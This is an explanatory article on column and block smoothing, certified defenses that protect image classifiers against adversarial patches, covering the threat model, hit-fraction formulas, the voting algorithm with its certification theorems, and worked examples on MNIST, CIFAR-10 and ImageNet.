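# Column and block smoothing: deterministic certificates against adversarial patches

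## Patch attacks and the idea of a provable defense

Column smoothing and block smoothing protect image classifiers against adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of a picture whose contents and position an attacker chooses to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Both methods classify the same picture many times, each time with everything blanked out except one strip (column smoothing) or one square (block smoothing), and return the class with the most votes. A small patch can reach only some of the strips or squares, so the vote counts can prove that no patch of a stated size would change the answer for a particular picture. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the two methods under these names in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*.

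### The attack

Most early research on fooling neural networks studied changes that were spread over every pixel and too faint for a person to notice. To make such changes, an attacker needs access to the digital image before it reaches the network. A patch attack doesn't require that access, because the attacker can print the patch and place it in the camera's view.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, demonstrated a patch attack with a sticker on a table. VGG16, a standard image network, classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker in the scene, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the patch, they adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the network's score for "toaster", while randomly varying the background picture and the patch's position, size and rotation. An attacker could therefore use the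 finished patch without knowing what else would be in the picture. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers led a road-sign classifier to the attackers' chosen wrong class in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

Patches can be much smaller than the toaster sticker if the attacker designs each one for a single image. In *LaVAN* (localized and visible adversarial noise), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) altered one 42 by 42 square in pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The square covered about 2% of the area and sat near a corner, away from the main object. The network changed its answer in 98% of their trials, but they had let the patch take values outside the range of real pixels, which no printed sticker could do. When they kept to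 valid pixel values and designed one patch to work on many pictures, 78.9% of attempts still produced a wrong class. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) repeated the 42 by 42 attack on a much larger set of 50,000 test pictures, and the accuracy of an undefended network fell from 75.61% to 11.00%. That patch size has since become the usual one for tests on large photographs.

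It is less clear how much of this carries over to commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, and worked reliably in the other two. They attribute the failures partly to a design common in these cars, in which the system, once it has detected a sign, remembers it until the car has passed. A hiding attack must therefore succeed whenever the sign could be detected. They also attacked without knowledge of the cars' software, but a defender can't assume that attackers will lack this knowledge, and the formal threat model doesn't assume it either.

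### The threat model

A threat model fixes what the attacker may do. Here the attacker may replace the pixels inside one square of m by m pixels, anywhere in the image, with any valid pixel values. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, write the square as a mask P, a grid of the same size as the image with ones inside the square and zeros elsewhere. If x is the original image and q holds the attacker's pixel values, the attacked image is

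x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ q,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Outside the square x′ equals x exactly. Inside it, nothing of x need survive.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, also assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network and every step of the defense and can design the patch against them. They point out that an attacker who controls a square may alter only part of it. A guarantee against the square therefore also covers any round or irregular sticker that fits inside it. The threat model excludes two separate stickers unless one square of the stated size contains both. It also excludes faint changes to the whole image, and Levine and Feizi state that their method gives no guarantee against these.

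### From broken defenses to certificates

The earliest defenses against patches tried to find the patch and neutralize it. Local Gradients Smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, dampens regions where pixel values jump sharply from one pixel to the next, as they tend to inside a patch. Digital Watermarking, by Jamie Hayes, masks dense clusters of pixels that have an unusually strong influence on the network's output. Both did well against attacks designed for an undefended network, but Chiang and colleagues then tested them against an attacker who knew the defense. For Local Gradients Smoothing, they included the dampening step in the calculation that optimizes the patch. Digital Watermarking's masking step has no usable gradient, so they computed gradients as if that step left the image unchanged. With 42 by 42 patches, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% for Local Gradients Smoothing and from 56%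 to 13% for Digital Watermarking, although this attacker could place patches only in the corners.

Attacks still get past newer defenses. *IAP* (2025) presents a patch attack that got past all six practical defenses it was tested against, including Digital Watermarking. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adapted attacks substantially bypass existing defenses for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, though one defense, PAD, held up fairly well.

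Testing cannot prove that a defense is robust, even one that has held up so far. A 42 by 42 square fits into a 299 by 299 image at 258 × 258 = 66,564 positions, and at each of them the attacker can fill 1,764 pixels freely. No one can try all the fillings. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a failed attack shows only that this specific attack found nothing. It describes the history of attack and repair as a "cat-and-mouse game", which certificates are meant to end.

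A certificate is a proof that no patch of the stated size, whatever its contents or position, can change the classifier's answer on a particular image. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the threat model. The first certified defense against patches, by Chiang and colleagues, used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer of the network could take under attack.

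Two percentages describe a defense of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images it classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share it both classifies correctly and certifies against patches of a given size. Suppose that, in a test set of ten images, the classifier labels eight correctly and certifies five of those eight against 5 by 5 patches. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy is 50%. If it also certifies one of the two images it gets wrong, that certificate is valid, since no 5 by 5 patch can change the classifier's wrong answer, but the image doesn't count toward certified accuracy.

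That leaves three images with correct answers and no certificate. There may be no successful patch for these images, because the method of proof may be too weak to certify every image that is safe. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified defenses, call such methods incomplete. If an attack on the three images succeeds on two, the accuracy under the worst possible patch is at most 60%, because two of the eight correct answers can be changed, and at least 50%, because of the five certificates. The last image stays undecided. Certified accuracy also depends on the patch size. With 9 by 9 patches, the same classifier would certify at most the same images and probably fewer.

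### Voting over altered copies

Unlike interval bound propagation, randomized smoothing does not have to follow the computation inside the network. Column and block smoothing belong to this family of defenses. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing as a provable defense in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). It makes many randomly altered copies of the image, uses an ordinary network to classify each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The network that classifies each copy is the base classifier, and the whole voting system is the smoothed classifier.

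The proof relies on a limit to how many votes an attacker can influence. Suppose there are 100 copies, the attacker can affect at most 20 of them, and the leading class has 70 votes to the runner-up's 25. In the worst case, the attacker moves 20 votes from the leader to the runner-up. The count becomes 50 to 45, so the prediction doesn't change. If the vote had been 60 to 35, the same attacker could have made it 40 to 55 and changed the prediction. This argument holds however the base classifier works and however clever the attacker is, so the base classifier can be as large as one likes.

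The right definition of "altered" depends on the attack. Cohen and colleagues add random noise to every pixel, which suits faint changes spread over the whole image. They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with black at 0 and white at 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified 49% of test images against changes of size 0.5 and 12% against changes of size 3. A 42 by 42 patch that turns black pixels white changes 1,764 pixels by 1 in each of three color channels, which gives a size of about 73, far too large for noise certificates to be of use.

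Blanking out pixels works better here, since an attacker gains nothing from changing a pixel that the base classifier never receives. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed this idea for attackers who may change a limited number of pixels, anywhere in the image and by any amount. Each copy of the image, called an ablation, keeps k randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with a special "no information" value. If the attacker has changed only a few pixels, most ablations contain none of them and are the same as they would be for the clean image. The probability that an ablation contains a changed pixel determines the size of the certificate. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, keeping 45 pixels gave a clean accuracy of about 97%, and the system certified the correct answer against any change to 8 pixels for at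 least half of the test images. Keeping only 5 pixels gave a clean accuracy of about 32%.

A 5 by 5 patch has 25 pixels, so protection against 8 changed pixels is not enough. But random pixel ablation also guards against changes scattered over the whole image, whereas the pixels of a patch all lie together. Column and block smoothing use that fact by keeping pixels that lie together as well. This also makes an exact vote count possible. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, so random pixel ablation has to rely on a sample, and its certificates hold only with high probability. A full-height strip in an image 32 pixels wide has just 32 possible positions (strips that run over the right edge continue at the left), so the base classifier can vote on all of them.

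### The datasets

Nearly all published results for these methods use three labeled image datasets. *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 60,000 grayscale images of digits for training and 10,000 for testing. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are small color pictures in ten classes. The version of ImageNet that researchers use for this work has photographs in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, so researchers scale and crop them to fit their network, commonly to 224 or 299 pixels a side.

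| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Accuracy of random guessing | Usual patch | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10% | 5 × 5 | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, color | 10 | 10% | 5 × 5 | 2.4% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 or 299 × 299, color | 1,000 | 0.1% | 42 × 42 | 3.5% or 2.0% |

MNIST is easy enough that many researchers consider it a toy dataset, and it gives odd results under ablation because a strip from the edge of a digit image is often entirely black. Researchers do most of their tuning on CIFAR-10. Of the three, ImageNet is the closest to photographs from a real camera.

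### The procedure from start to finish

Building and judging a smoothed classifier of this kind takes five steps, and the later ones depend on choices made in the earlier ones.

1. Pick the shape of the ablation: a full-height strip, a full-width strip or a square, and its width s in pixels. A wider strip gives the base classifier more to go on, but a patch then touches more of the strips.
2. Train the base classifier on ablated images, so that it learns to name the class from one strip or square alone. Blanked-out pixels need a code of their own that no real color shares, or the network would confuse "missing" with "black".
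3. For each image to be classified, run the base classifier on the ablation at every position and count the votes for each class. On a CIFAR-10 image that means 32 runs for strips and 32 × 32 = 1,024 for squares. The class with the most votes is the answer.
4. Check the margin, which is the leading class's vote count minus the runner-up's. Work out the hit count Δ, the largest number of ablations that one m by m patch can touch. Each touched ablation can cost the leader a vote and hand one to the runner-up, so a margin of more than 2Δ yields a certificate.
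5. Measure clean accuracy and certified accuracy for the stated patch size, on images that played no part in the training or in the choice of s. Levine and Feizi, for instance, chose their settings for MNIST and CIFAR-10 on 5,000 images and took their final figures from another 5,000.

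## Why one strip or square beats scattered pixels

An attacker can change a vote only if the ablation that produced it includes at least one pixel of the patch. The hit fraction is the share of all ablations that include a patch pixel. When it is smaller, a class needs a smaller lead to be certified. The hit fraction depends on how many pixels each ablation keeps and where those pixels lie.

### Three hit fractions

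Take an image h pixels high and w pixels wide, and a patch of m by m pixels. Random pixel ablation keeps k of the hw pixels. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(hw, k) possible ablations, and C(hw − m², k) of them take all their pixels from outside the patch. The rest hit it, so

hit fraction for k random pixels = 1 − C(hw − m², k) / C(hw, k).

When k and m² are both small compared with hw, the probability that at least one of the k pixels lands in the patch is roughly km²/hw, because each pixel has an m²/hw chance of landing there.

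For a column, suppose the patch starts at pixel column a and so ends at column a + m − 1. A strip of width s that starts at column i ends at column i + s − 1. The two overlap when i is at least a − s + 1 and at most a + m − 1, which gives m + s − 1 starting positions. Strips wrap around the edge, so there are w starting positions in all, and

hit fraction for a column = (m + s − 1) / w.

A square overlaps the patch only if it does so both horizontally and vertically. Each direction allows m + s − 1 starting positions, so

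hit fraction for a block = (m + s − 1)² / hw.

Levine and Feizi illustrate the difference with an 8 by 8 pixel image, a 3 by 3 patch and ablations that keep four pixels. If the four pixels are chosen at random, the fraction of ablations that miss the patch is (55 × 54 × 53 × 52) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61) = 0.537, so the hit fraction is 0.463. A 2 by 2 square also keeps four pixels, but it overlaps the patch at only 16 of its 64 positions, a hit fraction of 0.25. A column one pixel wide keeps eight pixels and overlaps the patch at 3 of its 8 positions, a hit fraction of 0.375, compared with 0.72 for eight random pixels.

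Connected and scattered ablations contain the same number of attacked pixels on average, but a connected shape concentrates them in fewer ablations. The average is km²/hw for any shape, as long as every pixel has the same chance of being kept. In the 8 by 8 example, that is 4 × 9 / 64 = 0.56 for both the random pixels and the square. A square that hits the patch contains 2.25 attacked pixels on average, against 1.2 for a random selection that hits it. The extra attacked pixels don't weaken the certificate, because a vote is already counted as lost in the proof if its ablation contains even one.

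The hit fraction rises roughly in proportion to km² for random pixels, but Levine and Feizi show that for a block it stays below 4 max(k, m²)/(hw).

### How many pixels each scheme can afford

On a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, a column of width 4 keeps 4 × 32 = 128 pixels. A 5 by 5 patch touches the column at 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of its 32 positions, a hit fraction of 25%. If the 128 pixels are chosen at random, the hit fraction is about 97%. Both kinds of ablation contain 3.1 attacked pixels on average, but with columns, all the attacked pixels fall in a quarter of the ablations.

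A hit fraction of 97% makes certification impossible. The random scheme estimates the leading class's share of the votes from a sample and treats every other vote as if it went to a single rival. It can therefore certify an image only if the leading class's share exceeds one half plus the hit fraction, which would require a share above 100% once the hit fraction reaches one half. On CIFAR-10, keeping 27 random pixels gives a hit fraction of 49.1% and keeping 28 gives 50.4%, so the scheme can keep at most 27 of the 1,024 pixels.

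Column and block smoothing can also certify a prediction only if the patch affects no more than half the votes, because no margin can be larger than the total number of votes. But they can keep many more pixels than scattered-pixel smoothing before reaching that limit. A column can be 11 pixels wide (15 of 32 positions hit), which leaves the base classifier 352 pixels, and a block can be 18 pixels wide (484 of 1,024 positions hit), which leaves it 324.

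The gap widens on larger images. On a 299 by 299 image with a 42 by 42 patch, the random scheme could keep at most 34 of 89,401 pixels. A column 25 pixels wide, the width Levine and Feizi used for ImageNet, keeps 7,475 pixels and has a hit fraction of 22%.

### What random pixel ablation certifies against patches

Levine and Feizi tested the random scheme against 5 by 5 patches by certifying against changes to any 25 pixels. On CIFAR-10, keeping 25 pixels gave 68.28% clean accuracy and 13.28% certified accuracy. Keeping 50 or more pixels gave no certificates, as the formula predicts. The certificates hold with 95% confidence.

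The 13.28% is low because 25 random pixels have a hit fraction of 46.5%, so the leading class must win more than 96.5% of all ablations. Few images can be classified correctly from almost any 25 pixels. In Levine and Feizi's earlier experiments, the base classifier was right on only 57.72% of such ablations of test images. They didn't try fewer than 25 pixels on CIFAR-10, so a smaller number might have certified somewhat more images.

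On MNIST, no tested number of scattered pixels gave a classifier that was both usable and certifiable. Certified accuracy peaked at 7.58% with five pixels, the smallest number tested, where clean accuracy was 32.44%. With 20 pixels, clean accuracy rose to 90.36% but certified accuracy fell to 0.10%, and with 25 pixels certified accuracy was zero.

Column smoothing at its best width certifies about 58% of CIFAR-10 images and 53% of MNIST images against the same patches, but only part of that improvement comes from the shape of the ablation. Column smoothing also counts its votes exactly and lets the base classifier cast no vote when no class scores high enough. Levine and Feizi tested a version without these two features, which drew columns at random and used the same estimation procedure as random pixel ablation. It certified up to 50.38% of images on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.32% on MNIST, so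 the shape accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-10 but a fairly small part of it on MNIST.

### More pixels or better pixels

A connected shape could help because it gives the base classifier more pixels at a similar hit fraction. It might also make each pixel more useful, since neighboring pixels form edges and textures that a network can recognize.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi found that connected shapes gave much higher clean accuracy than scattered pixels, with only slightly higher hit fractions. They compared the methods at the settings that certified the most images. The random scheme kept 5 pixels and had a calculated hit fraction of 15%. The best block was 8 pixels wide, with 64 pixels and a hit fraction of 18%, and the best column was 2 pixels wide, with 56 pixels and a hit fraction of 21%. Clean accuracy was about 32% for the random scheme, 96% for the block and 97% for the column.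 They conclude that the better accuracy more than makes up for the extra hits. They also point out that the base classifier's accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of pixels, since the column's classifier was substantially more accurate than the block's despite having fewer pixels.

But that last comparison is between two connected shapes, so it doesn't settle whether connected pixels are better than the same number of scattered ones. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results let us compare connected and scattered pixels at nearly equal pixel counts. In every row below, the base classifier casts one vote per ablation, for its top class.

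| Pixels kept | Arrangement | Hit fraction, 5 × 5 patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | random | 46.5% | 68.28% | 13.28% |
| 25 | one 5 × 5 square | 7.9% | 56.98% | 39.64% |
| 50 | random | 71.8% | 74.68% | 0% |
| 49 | one 7 × 7 square | 11.8% | 71.26% | 48.38% |
| 125 | random | 96.3% | 83.82% | 0% |
| 128 | one column of width 4 | 25.0% | 83.66% | 57.36% |

Scattered pixels match or beat connected pixels on clean accuracy. With 25 pixels, the scattered ones are 11 points more accurate, probably because a small square often lands on background while scattered pixels sample the whole scene. With around 125 pixels, the two are about equal. Clean accuracy is an imperfect guide to certification because it depends only on which class wins the vote, while a certificate also requires a wide margin. Still, the table suggests that the advantage of connected pixels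 comes almost entirely from their lower hit fraction, since the 5 by 5 square certifies three times as many images as 25 random pixels despite its lower clean accuracy.

### Several squares or columns at once

If scattered pixels are just as informative and their only disadvantage is their hit fraction, keeping a few separate squares might work better than keeping either one block or scattered pixels. The squares would show the base classifier different parts of the picture while raising the hit fraction only moderately. Levine and Feizi tested this on MNIST.

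To keep the squares from overlapping, they divided the image into a grid of s by s cells, and each ablation kept some number κ of those cells. The grid has N = ⌈h/s⌉ × ⌈w/s⌉ cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Along one side, an m-pixel patch can reach into at most ⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ + 1 cells, so it touches at most T = (⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ + 1)² cells in all. There are C(N, κ) ablations, of which at least C(N − T, κ) avoid every touched cell. The hit count is therefore at most

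C(N, κ) − C(N − T, κ).

If each cell is a single pixel, then N = hw and T = m², and dividing by C(N, κ) recovers the formula for random pixels. If κ = 1, the ablation is one square again, but it can start only at grid positions. Columns are counted the same way, with N = ⌈w/s⌉ and T = ⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ + 1.

On a 28 by 28 MNIST image, squares of width 4 give a grid of 49 cells, and a 5 by 5 patch touches 4 of them. There are 1,176 ways to keep two cells. Of these, 990 avoid the patch and 186 hit it, a hit fraction of 15.8%.

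The results below are for 5 by 5 patches. The base classifier could withhold its vote, which helps with MNIST's many all-black ablations.

| Ablation | Pixels kept | Hit fraction | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one square, width 4 | 16 | 8% | 87% | 38% |
| two squares, width 4 | 32 | 16% | 92% | 43% |
| three squares, width 4 | 48 | 23% | 95% | 42% |
| four squares, width 4 | 64 | 30% | 96% | 39% |
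| one square, width 8 (best single square) | 64 | 18% | 96% | 44% |
| one column, width 1 | 28 | 18% | 93% | 48% |
| two columns, width 1 | 56 | 33% | 96% | 39% |
| three columns, width 1 | 84 | 46% | 98% | 9% |
| one column, width 2 (best single column) | 56 | 21% | 97% | 53% |
| two columns, width 2 | 112 | 40% | 98% | 31% |

Two squares of width 4 do nearly as well as the best single square, with half as many pixels and a slightly lower hit fraction. Keeping pixels from two places therefore has some value, but certified accuracy already falls with a third square. Four squares of width 4 and one square of width 8 both keep 64 pixels and reach 96% clean accuracy. The four small squares have a hit fraction of 30% instead of 18%, and they certify 39% of images instead of 44%.

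Columns lose much more when they are split. Two columns of width 1 keep as many pixels as one column of width 2 and have clean accuracy within a percentage point of it, but the hit fraction rises from 21% to 33% and certified accuracy drops from 53% to 39%. The table includes every combination of several columns with a hit fraction below one half, so no other choice of width could have made several columns competitive for this patch size. Splitting may hurt columns more because a single column already runs from the top of the digit to the bottom, so a second one adds less new information.

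Using several squares also takes more computation. Two squares of width 4 require 1,176 ablations per image and four require 211,876, against 784 for a single square that can start anywhere. The experiment covered only MNIST, so it is weak evidence about photographs. On CIFAR-10, scattered pixels beat a small square by 11 points, which suggests that a second square could help more there.

### What the connected shapes give up

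Levine and Feizi note that the random scheme's 13.28% on CIFAR-10 is a certified accuracy against any 25 changed pixels, wherever they are. Column and block certificates don't provide that protection against scattered changes.

Column smoothing is much weaker against scattered pixel changes than against a patch. With columns of width 4 on CIFAR-10, a single changed pixel lies in four of the 32 strips. Three changed pixels in distant columns touch 12 strips, more than the 8 that a 5 by 5 patch can touch, so a certificate against the patch does not cover them. Four such pixels touch 16 strips, half of all the votes, so no margin is large enough to certify against them. Eight changed pixels, one in every fourth column, touch every strip. Random pixel ablation handles this kind of attack far better. In Levine and Feizi's earlier tests, the version that kept 75 pixels had a clean accuracy of 78.25%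 on CIFAR-10, and for at least half of the test images it certified the correct answer against any change to 7 pixels.

Two separate patches cause the same trouble. If two 5 by 5 patches are far enough apart, each touches 8 strips of width 4, so together they can affect half of the votes, which is enough to stop certification.

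## Counting every vote and computing the certificate

A patch can change only the votes of the ablations it touches, and with columns it touches at most m + s − 1 of them. Column smoothing certifies the prediction for an image by comparing this limit with the winning class's lead. The neural network is used only to produce the votes. Computing the certificate from the vote counts takes a few subtractions, which can be checked by hand.

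### The algorithm

The columns of an image w pixels wide are numbered from 0 to w − 1, and each class has a fixed index. In CIFAR-10, for instance, airplane is 0, cat is 3, dog is 5 and horse is 7.

1. For every i from 0 to w − 1, make a copy of the image that keeps pixel columns i to i + s − 1 and blanks out the rest. A strip that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy separately. Write f_c(x, i) = 1 if it votes for class c on strip i of image x, and f_c(x, i) = 0 if it doesn't.
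3. Add up the votes for each class: n_c(x) = f_c(x, 0) + f_c(x, 1) + … + f_c(x, w − 1).
4. Return the class with the most votes. If several classes tie for first place, return the one with the lowest index.
5. Compare the winner's count with the count of every other class to see whether a certificate holds for m by m patches.

In pseudocode:

```
function COUNT_VOTES(image x, strip width s):
    n[c] = 0 for every class c
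    for i = 0 to w - 1:
        keep = columns i, i+1, ..., i+s-1, each taken modulo w
        z = copy of x with all other columns set to BLANK
        for every class c:
            n[c] = n[c] + f(z, c)      # 1 for a vote, otherwise 0
    return n

function CERTIFY(votes n, strip width s, patch size m):
    c = class with the largest n[c]; on a tie, the lowest index
    D = m + s - 1                      # the hit count
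    for every other class r:
        extra = 1 if r < c, otherwise 0
        if n[c] < n[r] + extra + 2*D:
            return c, "no certificate"
    return c, "certificate"
```

The patch size m appears only in the second function, so the defender can collect the votes without knowing it and use the same votes to check every patch size.

Row smoothing runs the same loop over the h rows, and block smoothing runs it over all hw positions of the square block's upper-left corner. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, use the same modular indices for all three shapes. A block starting at row i and column j covers rows i to (i + s − 1) mod h and columns j to (j + s − 1) mod w, where "mod w" means counting restarts at 0 after w − 1.

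A base classifier in this scheme may vote for no class or for several classes on an ablation. The proofs hold in either case because they require only that each f_c(x, i) is 0 or 1.

### What the wrap-around does

Letting strips continue at the opposite edge makes every pixel column appear in the same number of strips. If strips of width 4 had to fit inside a 32-pixel-wide image, they could start at only 29 positions. Pixel column 0 would appear in one strip, while a column near the middle would appear in four. A 5 by 5 patch in the middle would touch 8 strips, but the same patch against the left edge would touch only 5, because no strip could start further left.

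With wrap-around, there are 32 strips, every pixel column appears in exactly four of them, and a 5 by 5 patch touches 8 strips wherever it lies. Without wrap-around, there would be only 29 strips, but the patch could still affect 8 votes because the certificate has to hold for its worst position.

The effect is much bigger for blocks. Of the block widths Levine and Feizi tried on CIFAR-10, 12 pixels certified the most images. A square of that width fits inside the image at 21 × 21 = 441 positions. A 5 by 5 patch in the middle touches the square at 16 × 16 = 256 of them, more than half, so even a unanimous vote could not support a certificate. With wrap-around, there are 1,024 positions, and the patch touches the square at only a quarter of them.

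In exchange, some ablations show pieces from opposite sides of the image. This happens at 3 of the 32 positions for strips of width 4 and at 583 of the 1,024 positions for squares of width 12. Of those 583 squares, 121 are split into four pieces, one in each corner of the image.

### The two theorems

Let c be the class that the smoothed classifier returns for an image x, and let x′ be any image that differs from x only inside one m by m square. Let 1[c > c′] equal 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower index than c, and 0 otherwise. Levine and Feizi prove one theorem for each shape.

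**Columns.** If, for every other class c′,

n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 1[c > c′] + 2(m + s − 1),

then the smoothed classifier also returns c for x′.

**Blocks.** If, for every other class c′,

n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 1[c > c′] + 2(m + s − 1)²,

then the smoothed classifier also returns c for x′.

The proof for columns has four steps.

Let the patch cover pixel columns a to a + m − 1. The strips that overlap it start at the Δ = m + s − 1 positions from a − s + 1 to a + m − 1, the same positions that give the hit fraction for columns. Near the left edge, some of these positions are negative and wrap around, so −1 becomes w − 1. The Δ strips are still all different as long as Δ is no larger than w. If Δ is larger, the theorem's condition can't hold, since no class can lead by more than w votes.

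*Bounding each vote count.* A strip that misses the patch is identical in x and x′, so the base classifier casts the same vote on it, provided the network is deterministic. On a strip that touches the patch, f_c can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. So n_c(x′) and n_c(x) differ by at most Δ for every class c.

*Bounding the margin.* Take any rival c′. In the worst case, the winner loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ:

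n_c(x′) − n_c′(x′) ≥ (n_c(x) − Δ) − (n_c′(x) + Δ) = n_c(x) − n_c′(x) − 2Δ.

By the theorem's condition, the right-hand side is at least 1[c > c′].

If c′ has a higher index than c, the margin of c over c′ on x′ is at least 0, so c either has more votes or wins the tie. If c′ has a lower index, the margin is at least 1, so c has more votes. This holds for every rival c′, so the answer for x′ is c.

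For blocks, the hit count is Δ = (m + s − 1)², and the other three steps are unchanged.

The proof for columns doesn't depend on the height of the patch. A certificate against 5 by 5 patches on a 32 by 32 image therefore also covers an attacker who changes a full-height strip 5 pixels wide, which is 160 pixels instead of 25. The proof for blocks doesn't cover such a strip, because a taller patch touches more blocks.

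### Why the factor is 2

The margin has to be 2Δ because moving a single vote from the winner to the rival changes the margin by two. The margin shrinks by only one when the attacker turns a vote for a third class into a vote for the rival, or gets a vote for the rival from an ablation that had abstained. An ablation that already voted for the rival gives the attacker nothing. The full 2Δ is therefore possible only if every ablation the patch touches had voted for the winner. The theorem assumes this regardless of where the winner's votes lie, so it can fail to certify an image that no patch could flip. Tighter checks that use the positions of the votes recover some of these images.

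### Four vote tables

For a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image with strips of width 4 and a 5 by 5 patch, the hit count is Δ = 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The prediction is certified only if the winning class leads every class with a higher index by at least 16 votes and every class with a lower index by at least 17.

If the patch covers pixel columns 10 to 14, only the votes of the eight strips that start at columns 7 to 14 can change. The strip starting at column 7 covers columns 7 to 10, so it is the first to reach the patch. If the patch covers columns 0 to 4, at the left edge, the eight strips start at columns 29, 30, 31, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The strip starting at column 29 is included because it wraps around the image and covers columns 29, 30, 31 and 0.

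The vote counts below are invented. Dog wins in all four images.

| Image | Cat (index 3) | Dog (index 5) | Horse (index 7) | Margin over runner-up | Margin needed | Worst case after the attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 24 | 3 | 19 | 17 | dog 16, cat 13 | yes |
| B | 9 | 20 | 3 | 11 | 17 | cat 17, dog 12 | no |
| C | 7 | 23 | 2 | 16 | 17 | dog 15, cat 15, cat wins the tie | no |
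| D | 2 | 23 | 7 | 16 | 16 | dog 15, horse 15, dog wins the tie | yes |

In image A, the attacker can move 8 votes from dog to cat, and dog still wins by three. In image B, the same change would make cat the winner. The vote counts therefore can't rule out a successful patch for image B, but they don't prove that one exists.

Images C and D have the same vote counts for the winner and the runner-up, so their outcomes differ only because the runner-up is a different class. The worst attack leaves a 15–15 tie in both images, and ties go to the class with the lower index. Image C could change to "cat" because cat has a lower index than dog, while image D stays "dog" because horse has a higher one.

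Many later papers use a simpler rule without the index term. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, require n_c(x) to be strictly greater than n_c′(x) + 2Δ, which means a margin of at least 17 in this example for any pair of classes. Only image D would lose its certificate under their rule, since the two rules differ only when the margin is exactly 2Δ. The stricter rule stays valid even if the software that runs the classifier breaks ties differently. For the same reason, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, always rank the true class behind any class with an equal count.

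The theorem depends on the margin, not the winner's share of the votes. Dog's 20 votes in image B are not enough because cat has 9. The theorem would certify an image with only 18 votes for airplane if the other 14 were split evenly among seven classes. Airplane's margin over each of them would be 16, which is enough because airplane has the lowest index and so wins every tie.

The same calculation gives similar margins, as a share of the votes, for the other usual settings. On MNIST, with strips of width 2 and a 5 by 5 patch, the winning class must lead by 12 of the 28 votes. On ImageNet, with images 299 pixels wide, strips of width 25 and a 42 by 42 patch, it must lead by 132 of 299. On CIFAR-10, with blocks of width 12, it must lead by 512 of 1,024, which is half the votes, as with columns of width 4. In each case, the lead must be one vote larger if the rival class has a lower index.

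### The largest patch an image can withstand

The theorem answers yes or no for a given patch size. Solving it for m gives the largest patch for which one image has a certificate. For every rival c′, compute n_c(x) − n_c′(x) − 1[c > c′], and let G be the smallest of these numbers. The condition for columns is 2(m + s − 1) ≤ G, so

largest m for columns = ⌊G/2⌋ − s + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For blocks, the condition is 2(m + s − 1)² ≤ G, and

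largest m for blocks = ⌊√(G/2)⌋ − s + 1.

If the result is zero or negative, the image has no certificate for any patch, not even a single pixel.

Image A has G = 19 − 1 = 18, so it is certified against patches up to 9 − 4 + 1 = 6 pixels wide. Image B, which failed certification against 5 by 5 patches, has G = 10 and is still certified against 2 by 2 patches. Image C is certified against patches up to 4 by 4, and image D up to 5 by 5.

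Apart from the tie term, the formula is half the margin, rounded down, minus s − 1. The tie term matters only if the margin is even and the closest rival has a lower index, in which case it reduces the certified patch width by one pixel, as in image C. Half of an odd margin rounds down to the same value with or without the tie term.

For columns, two more votes of margin raise the certified patch width by one pixel, and one more pixel of strip width lowers it by one. Widening the strips by one pixel therefore helps an image only if it raises the margin by more than two votes. Even a one-pixel patch touches s strips, so an image needs a margin of at least 2s votes to get any certificate, which is 8 votes for strips of width 4 and 50 votes for strips of width 25.

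In block smoothing, each extra pixel of patch width raises the required margin by more than the one before. With squares of width 12, going from a 5 by 5 patch to a 6 by 6 patch raises the margin by 66 votes, from 512 to 578, and going to a 7 by 7 patch adds another 70.

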